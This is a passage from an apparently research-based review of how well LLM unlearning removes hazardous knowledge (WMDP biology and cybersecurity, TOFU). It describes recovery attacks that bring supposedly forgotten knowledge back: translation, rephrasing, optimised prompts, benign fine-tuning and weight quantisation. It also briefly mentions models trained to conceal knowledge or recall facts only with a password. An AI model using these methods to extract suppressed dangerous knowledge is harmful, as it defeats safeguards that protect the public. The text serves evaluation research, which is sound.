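The study gives no such score for the base model on the combined questions, so the overlap scores can't show how much of these drops unlearning caused. Joining two questions changes how any model answers. In one example, the base model worded Euler's theorem quite differently when the question followed one about norovirus, which would lower its overlap score without any unlearning. For WMDP, joining the questions raised the perplexity of the answers from 1.4 to 2.1 in the base model and from 108 to 574 in the gradient-ascent model, so it probably did degrade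 the unlearned model's answers more. The perplexity of 108 on harmless questions alone also shows that the unlearned model was already impaired before a dangerous question was added.

### The same question in other words

Maini and colleagues warned that unlearning might change a model's output only for prompts close to a particular phrasing. Doshi and Stickland tested this on models unlearned with LLMU and RMU. They translated the questions, replaced technical terms with everyday words, turned questions into poems, or put five solved questions from an unrelated school subject before them. They report that such changes raised accuracy more than ten-fold, and by up to 1,750%.

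Those figures are correct but easy to misread. The ten-fold rises came from translation, and only in Llama-3-8B unlearned with LLMU. Solved examples raised accuracy by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in the cases where they worked best. The starting scores were also extremely low, at 3.0% on biology and 1.0% on cybersecurity, because a reply that didn't pick an option counted as wrong. Accuracy is then a product:

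accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answered

Doshi and Stickland give the accuracy and the accuracy on answered questions, and dividing one by the other gives the share answered.

| Model and subject | Prompt | Accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | Original | 3.0% | 5% | 59.4% |
| | Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 48.6% |
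| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Original | 1.0% | 2% | 51.4% |
| | Farsi | 17.8% | 38% | 46.8% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | Original | 10.8% | 36% | 29.6% |
| | Five solved examples | 21.3% | 70% | 30.4% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | Original | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% |
| | Hindi | 29.3% | 91% | 32.1% |

The LLMU models had mostly stopped answering. But in Hindi, the biology model answered three-quarters of the questions and got nearly half of those right, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. Translating a question doesn't supply the biology needed to answer it, so much of the knowledge must have survived. The base model had scored 71.0% in English. Its score in Hindi would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the language.

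For RMU, the same table supports a much weaker conclusion. The new prompts doubled accuracy by getting the model to answer more often. When it answered, it was right only about 30% of the time, not far above chance. Doshi and Stickland also took the best result from many prompts, which favours prompts that did well by luck. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports compatible results from tests of eight methods. RMU and TAR withstood changes to the prompt, while ELM reached 57.3% accuracy after the testers added filler text in Hindi. RMU's resistance doesn't prove that it removes knowledge, because a random vector in the middle of the network could block the knowledge under every phrasing.

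Refusal training is the clearest case where the result depends on how a question is phrased. Gu and colleagues tested a method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The model refused many open questions but did well on multiple-choice versions. When they applied the same training to a model already unlearned with RMU, it refused 63.4% of questions when first asked, but only 26.2% both the first time and when asked again. For other methods, the language of the question matters too. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports that after NPO, a model no longer gave some facts in one language, but they were still available in others, including languages that the unlearning hadn't used.

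### Scoring worse than a guesser

Someone who knows nothing about virology gets about 25% on a four-option test by guessing, so a much lower score on the forget set needs an explanation, though researchers often treat lower as better. On 1,270 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.2 points, so even 20% is too low to be bad luck. Doshi and Stickland used one ready-made model. For the others, they searched for training settings that brought accuracy below 20%, so they selected models that scored lower than a model with no knowledge of virology would.

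The explanation depends on whether the model answers. If it doesn't, a low score mostly measures silence or gibberish, as with LLMU. If it answers every question and still scores 5%, it is avoiding the right option, which takes information about which option is right. Anyone could exploit this. Discard the model's choice, pick at random from the other three, and you'd be right 95/3 ≈ 32% of the time, which beats guessing. The unlearning has then turned the model's answers into a cue. (A fixed preference for one letter can also pull a score slightly below 25%, so it is worth shuffling the options first.)

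Gradient ascent tends to overshoot because it keeps lowering the right answer's probability past the point that ignorance would explain. TOFU's forget quality can detect this, because it counts a truth ratio far above the reference model's as a mismatch. Accuracy on WMDP can detect it only if the researcher treats 25%, the chance level, as a target and not as a ceiling. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several earlier methods gave answers on TOFU that overlapped with the truth much less than those of a model trained without the forget set, and that most of the answers were nonsense. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) describes a related "Streisand effect", where a model's unusual confidence or uncertainty about forgotten examples makes them stand out.

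### Traces that unlearning leaves behind

A model with normal scores may still be recognisable as unlearned. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish models unlearned on WMDP with RMU or NPO from their base models. It was over 90% accurate even on responses to prompts unrelated to the forget set, and larger models were easier to detect. The clearest traces were in the activations just before the output.

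A model that had never seen the forget set should answer unrelated prompts much as the base model does, so changes in those answers after unlearning are side effects. They don't show whether any knowledge survived. They also may not be specific to unlearning, since ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model writes too. A suitable sham control would be to fine-tune the base model on a harmless topic for the same number of steps.

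Traces can also reveal what the developer wanted to remove. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (FUMA, 2025), Mou, Deepak and colleagues made models unlearn a single question, then tried to pick it out of five candidates. With access to the weights, they succeeded 99% of the time. They computed how strongly further training on each question would change the weights, and compared the changes in the small add-on layers that had carried out the unlearning with those in the rest of the network. This method works only if the add-on layers are still separate, and a simpler version that ignored them succeeded only 40.5% of the time. From the models' written answers alone, GPT-4 found the right question 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. So when the forget set is tiny and the model stays coherent, the weights can reveal the unlearned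 question even though the answers look normal.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) concludes that scores based on output alone can overestimate unlearning, because recoverable structure may remain in the activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, using a score for whether a model recognises an item that is designed to work even when the model hides what it knows. The score stayed between 0.63 and 0.93 for models trained to conceal knowledge, compared with roughly 0.3 for items they didn't know. After unlearning with RMU, however, the score for the open model Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.35 for unknown items, so by this measure the model appeared not to have the knowledge.

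But unlearning only cybersecurity also lowered recognition of biology from 0.91 to 0.68 and of chemistry from 0.76 to 0.51. A low score after RMU is also ambiguous, because RMU replaces the normal activations on forget-set text with a meaningless signal. This could prevent the model from recognising an item even if the knowledge is still stored in its weights.

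## Can a recovery test teach the model what it was meant to detect?

A model can answer wrongly after unlearning and still have the knowledge. Recovery tests check for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few examples, or by putting an optimised prompt in front of each question. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning with RMU, 29.9% afterwards, and 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set. This suggests that the model had the knowledge all along.

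Recovering knowledge through fine-tuning or prompting shows that unlearning failed only if the test itself didn't teach the model that knowledge. When a test supplies the knowledge it is meant to detect, which is called information injection, successful unlearning looks like a failure.

### Better answers about people the model had never read about

The experiment with Phi-1.5 shows the problem most clearly, because the model came out before TOFU existed and had no knowledge of it to recover. Feng and colleagues used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each, and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Facts about one invented person shouldn't help with another, yet accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. (This reasoning requires all ten questions about an author to be on the same side of the split. The paper treats the questions as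 concerning different people but doesn't describe how it divided them.)

Feng and colleagues blame "spurious correlations" in the benchmark without identifying them. The simplest candidate is the format, since a small model may not reliably reply with a letter until it has seen some examples. The right options may also differ from the wrong ones in length or style. And some answers can be guessed from general knowledge. TOFU's author from Kuwait City is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and one from Tokyo Takashi Nakamura, so a model that knows which names are common in which places could often pick the right one. Fine-tuning on the same questions with randomly assigned answers would help separate these explanations, because it would still teach the model to reply with a letter but not which kind of option tends to be right.

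### Could the answers fit into a prompt?

An optimised prompt is a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that a computer finds by trial and error because it makes the model answer better. The string usually looks like nonsense. In the test that Feng and colleagues examine, a single string of 100 tokens, placed before every question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. They ask whether the string could have contained the answers. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so they estimate:

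- needed: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
- available: 100 tokens × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Here 32,000 is roughly the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary. On this estimate the answers would just fit.

The estimate of what is needed is too high, because it ignores guessing. A prompt could list the answers to 520 questions, which takes 1,040 bits, and leave the model to guess the other 780. It would get a quarter of those right, for a total of 715 out of 1,300, or 55%. The most efficient code needs much less:

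bits per question = log₂4 − H(0.55) − 0.45 × log₂3 ≈ 2 − 0.99 − 0.71 ≈ 0.29

H(0.55), about 0.99 bits, is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is among the 55% that are right. The code can save those bits because it doesn't matter which answers are wrong, and another 0.71 because it doesn't matter which wrong option the model picks. That leaves about 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, a quarter of what the prompt could hold.

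So the answers would fit in the prompt more easily than Feng and colleagues thought. But any 100-token text has the same capacity. For the prompt to work as an answer key, the search would have had to obtain the answers, and the model would have had to decode them. The testers ran the search on fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits. The search also favoured prompts that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the base model, which could answer many of the questions correctly, but this too depended on the questions used in the search. Nobody had trained the model to decode the answers to 1,300 questions from a string of nonsense.

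Feng and colleagues also tried to demonstrate injection directly. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted. They used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that copy, then gave the prompt to the original model, which had never undergone unlearning. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that optimised prompts can inject knowledge of the forget set.

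The demonstration is weaker than it looks, because a real recovery test doesn't optimise its prompt on a model that has been trained on the exam. The extra 14 points may also have come from the prompt making a small model better at multiple-choice questions, rather than from injected answers. A suitable sham control would be a prompt optimised in the same way on a copy that had memorised wrong answers. If that prompt helped the original model just as much, the improvement would not have come from the memorised answers.

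### What a few examples can give away

Seven answers to four-option questions contain at most 14 bits, which is far too little to specify a list of 1,300 answers but enough to pick out one rule from 16,384. If a single rule works for many questions, a few examples can raise the score on all of them.

For example, if the longest option were right in 40% of the questions, a model that knew no biology could learn to pick it and beat guessing by 15 percentage points. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models do much better on the WMDP biology questions with exploitable patterns than on the others. Removing those questions leaves 868 of about 1,270.

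A few examples can also correct a bias that unlearning has created. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that a small model unlearned with RMU chose option A for 62% of the questions, up from 25% before unlearning. Any training that restores the balance between the letters would raise the score. The increase would not be evidence that the training had injected knowledge, because the model would only be using knowledge it had retained.

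Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that most recovery is repair of general machinery that unlearning damaged. By their measure, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France weakens the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, because both facts rely on the same machinery for recalling capitals. Training on other facts could then restore that machinery. In 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning, accuracy on the forgotten material never recovered above the level it had during unlearning when loss on the retain data first rose by 0.1%. Fine-tuning could therefore undo only the forgetting that came with general damage.

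The model's score rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after five examples. Five examples can't have taught it hundreds of separate facts, and the new score was close to the base model's, so most of the gain probably came from knowledge the model still had. Shortcuts could also have contributed, and repeating the test on the 868 questions that *Deep Ignorance* keeps would be a simple way to check.

### Choosing a letter or producing an answer

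The result of a recovery test also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. A tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. Or the tester can leave out the letters and compare how probable the model finds the text of each option:

score of an option = log p(option text | question) / number of tokens in the option

Dividing each option's score by its length keeps short options from scoring higher just because they are short. The tester can also let the model write freely and check whether the reply is right.

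When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models unlearned with RMU and NPO, accuracy by letter tended to return to the base model's level. Accuracy by option text didn't recover in the same way, particularly after NPO. The gap was just as large for the optimised prompt, which scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% on open-ended answers. They warn that such prompts may overstate a model's knowledge by improving only its multiple-choice accuracy.

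The paper does not make clear how the 26.3% was scored. The main text describes checking what the model wrote. Blind guessing would score close to zero on that test, so 26.3% would indicate considerable knowledge. The caption of the corresponding graph instead suggests a choice between option texts, where guessing gives 25% and 26.3% would indicate almost no knowledge. In either case, the prompt improved this score very little, according to the caption.

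The gap can arise without injection, because choosing a letter only requires recognising the answer, while writing it requires recalling it, and unlearning can affect the two differently. Sondej and Yang tried a training objective that strongly prevented a model from recalling harmful answers but didn't stop it from recognising them among four options. So a model can fail to write an answer and still have some of the knowledge behind it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compares 12 unlearning methods, makes the related point that the same multiple-choice result can come from very different behaviour after unlearning.

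Even the comparison between unlearning methods can depend on the answer format. Feng and colleagues looked for short strings that would make a model answer each of 100 biology questions correctly. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, these strings were slightly harder to find after RMU or NPO than in the base model. When it had to write the answer out, they were harder to find after RMU but easier after NPO.

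### An injection budget

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for recovery tests. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means it should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including open-ended questions. They want testers to report results for several answer formats side by side, and to disclose an injection budget, a limit on how much information the test may supply. They admit that their own measures, such as counting the bits in a prompt, are crude.

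A measure that already includes a kind of budget is the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = length of the answer / length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it

If a four-token prompt makes a model write a specific ten-token answer, the prompt probably did not supply the whole answer. Feng and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio of answer length to prompt length as strong evidence that the information is present, and a low ratio as inconclusive. For WMDP biology, the median ratio was 2.50 in the base model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, NPO made the answers harder to extract, although the success rate for the same written answers had gone up.

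For fine-tuning, a possible budget comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples that also helps it with new ones:

excess description length = total loss on the training answers, each measured just before the model trains on it − n × final loss per new question

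Here n is the number of training examples, and losses are in bits. Suppose a model trains on 100 questions with four options. If its loss averages 1.7 bits per question when it first sees them, the total is 170 bits. If its loss on new questions averages 1.5 bits after training, the second term is 150 bits, and the model has absorbed 20 bits. With random answers, the expected result is zero however long the training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions.

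A limit in bits can rule out the wholesale copying of answers, but not a useful cue such as "pick the longest option", which would take only a few bits. Donoway and colleagues illustrate the general point with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with either "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows the model which kind of reply the tester wants, and the model may then do far better on every other question without having learned any arithmetic. They also warn that learning a format produces an early spike in the measure, and recommend counting only the tokens of the answer.

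The extreme case is training that supplies no right answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained snapshots of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on arithmetic problems and rewarded its answers at random. Their paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, proves that such rewards contain no information about which answers are right. A snapshot from early in the second stage of the model's training started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 percentage points on average. A snapshot from the end of the first stage started at 2.5% and gained only 4.3 points, although it gained 79.5 points when correct answers were rewarded.

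If an unlearned model improved in this way, the rewards could not have taught it the answers. But the method is unreliable. Across twelve snapshots from the second stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, so a failure to improve would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. Mao and colleagues tested only ordinary models, not unlearned ones.

At the other extreme, the tester trains the model on part of the forget set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this with its own unlearned model and recovered little beyond the facts used in that training. Counting those facts as recovered would have made the unlearning look much worse than it was.

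### Does related text restore more knowledge?

Testers often avoid the forget set and fine-tune on harmless text instead, which researchers call benign relearning. Hu and colleagues included such texts in their BLUR benchmark to find out whether a text's topic matters. For each forget set they prepared one text on a closely related topic, one on a more distant topic, and 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. They then measured how much of the wording of the base model's answers came back. These are the results after gradient ascent:

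| Unlearned material | Before fine-tuning | Close topic | Distant topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the text is more relevant. Their results for famous people fit this less well. Text about car brands, the distant topic, worked almost as well as text about films and celebrities after unlearning with gradient ascent, and slightly better after NPO (0.26 against 0.25).

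Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in the comparison. Hu and colleagues had trained on each text for one full pass, so the longer texts updated the model's weights more times. Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps, measured recovery after each step and reported the highest value. Most of the close topic's advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other two texts.

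The filler can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter, so injection can't explain that recovery. Some of the recovery may still not be recovered knowledge, because the score counts wording shared with the base model. A damaged model that starts writing normal sentences again will score higher even if its facts are wrong. Taking the highest of several fluctuating scores also raises all the results somewhat.

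The text on the closely related topic, by contrast, contained some answers. Hu and colleagues wanted texts without answers to the test questions, but their passage about Harry Potter gives his date of birth, and one question asks for his birthday.

### The same sentence with a different name

Yoon and colleagues propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. They measure the similarity of two sentences by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

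similarity = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer sentence

To test the idea, they took a model trained on all of TOFU and made it unlearn ten authors. The target questions gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then fine-tuned the model either on other questions about the same ten authors (same topic) or on questions asking for the full names of different authors (same structure). The average similarity to the target questions and answers was 0.23 for the same-topic set and 0.45 for the same-structure set.

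Only the second set worked well. In one comparison, the model gave none of the forgotten names after 47 steps of training on the same topic. When it was trained on data with the same structure instead, it gave 20% of them after 11 steps and 80% after 23. A reply counted only if it contained the exact full name.

The failure of the first set is surprising because that set contains the names. One of its answers gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, while the target question is who was born there. The model evidently didn't learn to recall the name from the birthplace. A text can therefore contain the missing information without teaching it in a form the test detects, so counting the facts in a training text can overstate how much the model learned from it.

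The second set contains none of the forgotten names, so fine-tuning on it can't have supplied them. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this with a reference model that was never trained on the ten authors. It gave none of the names after the same fine-tuning on either set, so the names must have survived unlearning in the original model.

The fine-tuning did supply an answer template. TOFU's answers to these questions tend to begin with "The full name of the author is" or something similar. Yoon and colleagues compared the model's loss on these stock words with its loss on the name, and the ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Unlearning had mainly taught the model not to begin the sentence. When they gave the unlearned model the opening up to the name, it completed about 90% of the sentences correctly without any fine-tuning.

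So the result reveals hidden knowledge, and the template makes it accessible. The same kind of training had improved Phi-1.5 when there was nothing to recover, but those questions offered four options, and a model can learn what right options look like without knowing the answer. No template will lead a model to the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti if it has never seen the name or anything that points to it. When a test asks for an exact answer that can't be guessed, learning the format is therefore not enough to pass it.

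Another of their experiments lacks that protection. They made Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter trivia, then fine-tuned it on similarly worded questions about other stories, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" GPT-4o graded its answers to ten Harry Potter questions, and the grades rose sharply. Fine-tuning on the passage about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passage at least partly answered five of the ten questions. But some grades ended up higher than the base model's before unlearning. Recovered knowledge can't explain that part of the rise, so the model had probably also learned to write the kind of answer that GPT-4o grades highly.

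The evidence that structure matters more than topic is strongest for TOFU, where the questions are unusually uniform. In BLUR, the texts on close and distant topics differ in similarity by less than 0.02, too little to explain much, and the measure counts shared words as well as shared structure. In a test on WMDP, Yoon and colleagues rewrote passages from a forgotten article about enzymes, replacing the key terms with nonsense such as "basilican motif". Training on this text restored almost all of the forgotten information, and worked much better than training on nonsense written in the style of the test questions. This is good evidence that the model was not just learning the test's format. But the rewritten passages still named the enzyme, so they didn't remove the topic completely.

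As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues reword the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model can't satisfy the training by suppressing one template. After 25 steps of this unlearning, supplying the opening of the answer still brought back 30% of the names, and after more steps it brought back none. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember. Its answers about the other authors had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct wording, compared with 0.10 for the model that went through standard unlearning. That second model could hardly answer questions about any author, so part of what the fine-tuning restored was probably its general ability to answer such questions.

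## How can hidden knowledge be told apart from new learning?

A rising score in a recovery test may come from knowledge the model still held or from the test itself. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know how much the score would have risen if the model had no knowledge left to recover.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

One solution is to fine-tune the model on facts that are no help with the facts in the test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949, and that the model had learned this in training. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights afterwards should be the same in both cases, apart from the usual randomness of training. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and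 U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Knowledge counts as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, so nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights. This definition suits only answers that nobody could guess. General knowledge can narrow down a founding date, for example by ruling out 1748 but not 1949.

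Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 157.

The fine-tuning gets the model to answer this kind of question again, but it can't supply the 157 missing answers. If accuracy on those questions rises well above guessing, the answers were probably still in the weights. The tester can also train for much longer than in the usual recovery test, where a larger training set might give answers away.

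They built four datasets, all with multiple-choice questions. One asks for the years of major events in the 20th century. The second divides MMLU into ten broad subject areas that share little information. The third keeps 785 of WMDP's 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates or questions that need a skill. The fourth gives random birth years to invented people, which the model first has to learn by fine-tuning. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They report

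recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

where both accuracies are for the held-out facts. For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't change this much. Even when they turned up RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

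The recovery rate isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25% and so has a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both models' scores lowers a recovery rate of 88% to 81%, which is still high. The correction matters more for the invented birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best accuracy was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a model with no knowledge would therefore have a recovery rate of just over 31%. So the test found little remaining knowledge after these two methods, but a lot after RMU.

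Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. The evidence comes from a single dataset, and the result is fragile. An earlier version of the birthdays dataset listed a few names twice, with different dates, and retraining did recover the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it for those two methods.

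Questions about independent facts can also share a shortcut. *Deep Ignorance*, which reduced WMDP biology to 868 questions, reports that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows no biology but learned this rule from the 628 training questions would have a recovery rate of 66%. Deeb and Roger ran their never-trained control only on the birthday questions, where every option is a year and length doesn't help a model guess. Their questions about historical events also have only years as options, so the high recovery there is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the high recovery on WMDP.

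They also tested a model that certainly still had the information. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, until it got 98% right, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The model had to keep answering about other people's birthdays, so the test can uncover hidden facts even when the model still gives similar ones.

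A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence than a success. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. A developer could also train a model to recall facts only when the prompt contains a password. If that training withstood fine-tuning, the test would miss facts that the password could still retrieve. The design also doesn't extend to skills, because nobody can divide an ability like writing code into two halves that don't help each other.

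### Giving the same test to a model that never knew

Some researchers instead count the training steps a model needs to regain its old score. Deeb and Roger object that this number means little without a baseline. A reference model can provide one:

hidden knowledge ≈ score of the unlearned model after the test − score of the reference model after the same test

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. Their forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. A reference model trained without these pictures recognised just under half of them, because it had learned about aeroplanes from the other 4,500. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level, so by that measure they had worked. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models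 on the retain set alone. The reference model's accuracy on the forget set stayed the same, while the accuracy of models unlearned with methods such as SCRUB rose to nearly 100%.

New learning can't explain the rise, because the fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures and the reference model gained nothing from it. Repair of general damage can't explain it either, because a repaired model should recover only to the reference model's level. Most plausibly, the unlearned models still held information about the forgotten pictures.

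With typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes, the reference model recognised nearly all of them without having seen them, which left no gap to measure. The baseline can also rise during fine-tuning. When Siddiqui and colleagues added some of the forgotten aeroplanes to the fine-tuning data, the reference model got better at recognising the rest. It didn't improve this way when the forget set consisted of unusual pictures from all ten classes. A researcher who assumed a fixed baseline of 50% would have counted the improvement on aeroplanes as recovered knowledge.

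In a more extreme case, *Erased, but Not Gone* trained ten reference models without any pictures from one class, then showed each model five pictures from that class. Seven of the ten went on to recognise at least 90% of new pictures from the class. Reaching 90% in this test is therefore not evidence of hidden knowledge, although reaching it quickly may be. The seven reference models needed 44 to 48 passes through the training data, while models unlearned with a method called SSD needed 25 to 35. Models unlearned with another method, SCRUB, needed only 4 or 5, but by then their accuracy on all the other classes was 0%. A model that put every picture in the forgotten class would get the same result.

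Retraining a large language model without the forget set is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) controlled what the fine-tuning text could reveal. They made Llama-2-7b unlearn Harry Potter, then fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. With TOFU, they similarly left out the title of one book by each invented author. According to the paper, the remaining text was not enough to infer the missing names and titles, but the models still produced them in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, which could mean either that it removed more knowledge or that it hid the knowledge better.

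They also varied how well the model had learned something before unlearning. They trained Llama-2-7b on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times, and made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. Then they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in 100% of tests if the original lists had contained it seven times, 97% if five times, 23% if three times and 0% if once. This difference must come from what the model had learned before unlearning. They did not test a model that had never seen the pair, but the 0% for a single appearance already makes it unlikely that the fine-tuning taught the association.

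### Models that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to a real reference model for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts about risky biology. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents, every one that contained at least two terms from a list. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

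These filtered models had little or nothing to recover, and fine-tuning them on ordinary Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Since the Wikipedia text hadn't helped the filtered models, the recovery after circuit breaking probably came from knowledge that was still in the model.

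In another test, the researchers trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the risky topics. These papers do contain relevant knowledge, so a filtered model that improves is largely learning it for the first time. Its rate of improvement serves as a baseline, and an unlearned model that improves much faster started with an advantage. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models with the unlearning-style safeguards.

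In two tests, the filtered models improved in ways that are hard to explain as recovered knowledge. In the first, the researchers searched for a change to a model's activations that would make it answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied that change to new questions. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect the change helped the models use general tricks for multiple-choice exams.

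The second gain came from false information. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the papers with errors, expecting the wrong biology to lower the scores further. Instead, training on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The errors can't have taught the models the right answers, though an imperfect rewrite may have left some true statements in place. The researchers guess that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

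Filtered models are imperfect references. Some relevant text probably slipped through, and the filter also removed harmless biology. The filtered models scored at chance when they rated each answer separately, but they did slightly better than models with circuit breaking on multiple-choice questions. The range for comparison is also narrow, because the researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full WMDP biology test, four points more than always picking the longest option would score.

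### Changes that contain no answers

A tester can avoid teaching the model anything about a subject by changing the model in a way unrelated to that subject. The clearest example is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values (only 16 in 4-bit quantisation). If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding turns both into 0.5 and cancels the change. The rounding uses no information about the forget set, so it can't supply any answers.

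In a test on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gradient difference cut the average probability of the right answers from 0.992 to 0.028. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 0.672, compared with 0.104 for a reference model. The same rounding raised the probability from 0.067 to 0.649 for RMU, but only from 0.088 to 0.210 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that had changed the weights two to four times as much as gradient difference had. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the probabilities.

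Larger changes to the weights are harder to undo by rounding them (quantisation), whether or not the changes removed any knowledge. A model that still fails after quantisation may therefore hold as much hidden knowledge as one that recovers. The result also depends on how forgetting is measured. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of roughly 400 small models that had been put through unlearning with eight methods. They scored each measure of forgetting from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that rounding didn't make the knowledge seem to return. The probability of the right answer scored 0.60, while the overlap between the model's written answer and the right one scored 0.93. So rounding often made the right answer more probable without making the models write it.

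Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject also supplies no answers, though it can repair a damaged model. In 2026, a researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems. The original model had scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. MMLU, the general exam, serves as the control in this table. (IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know, and ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning withstand fine-tuning.)

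| Unlearning method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
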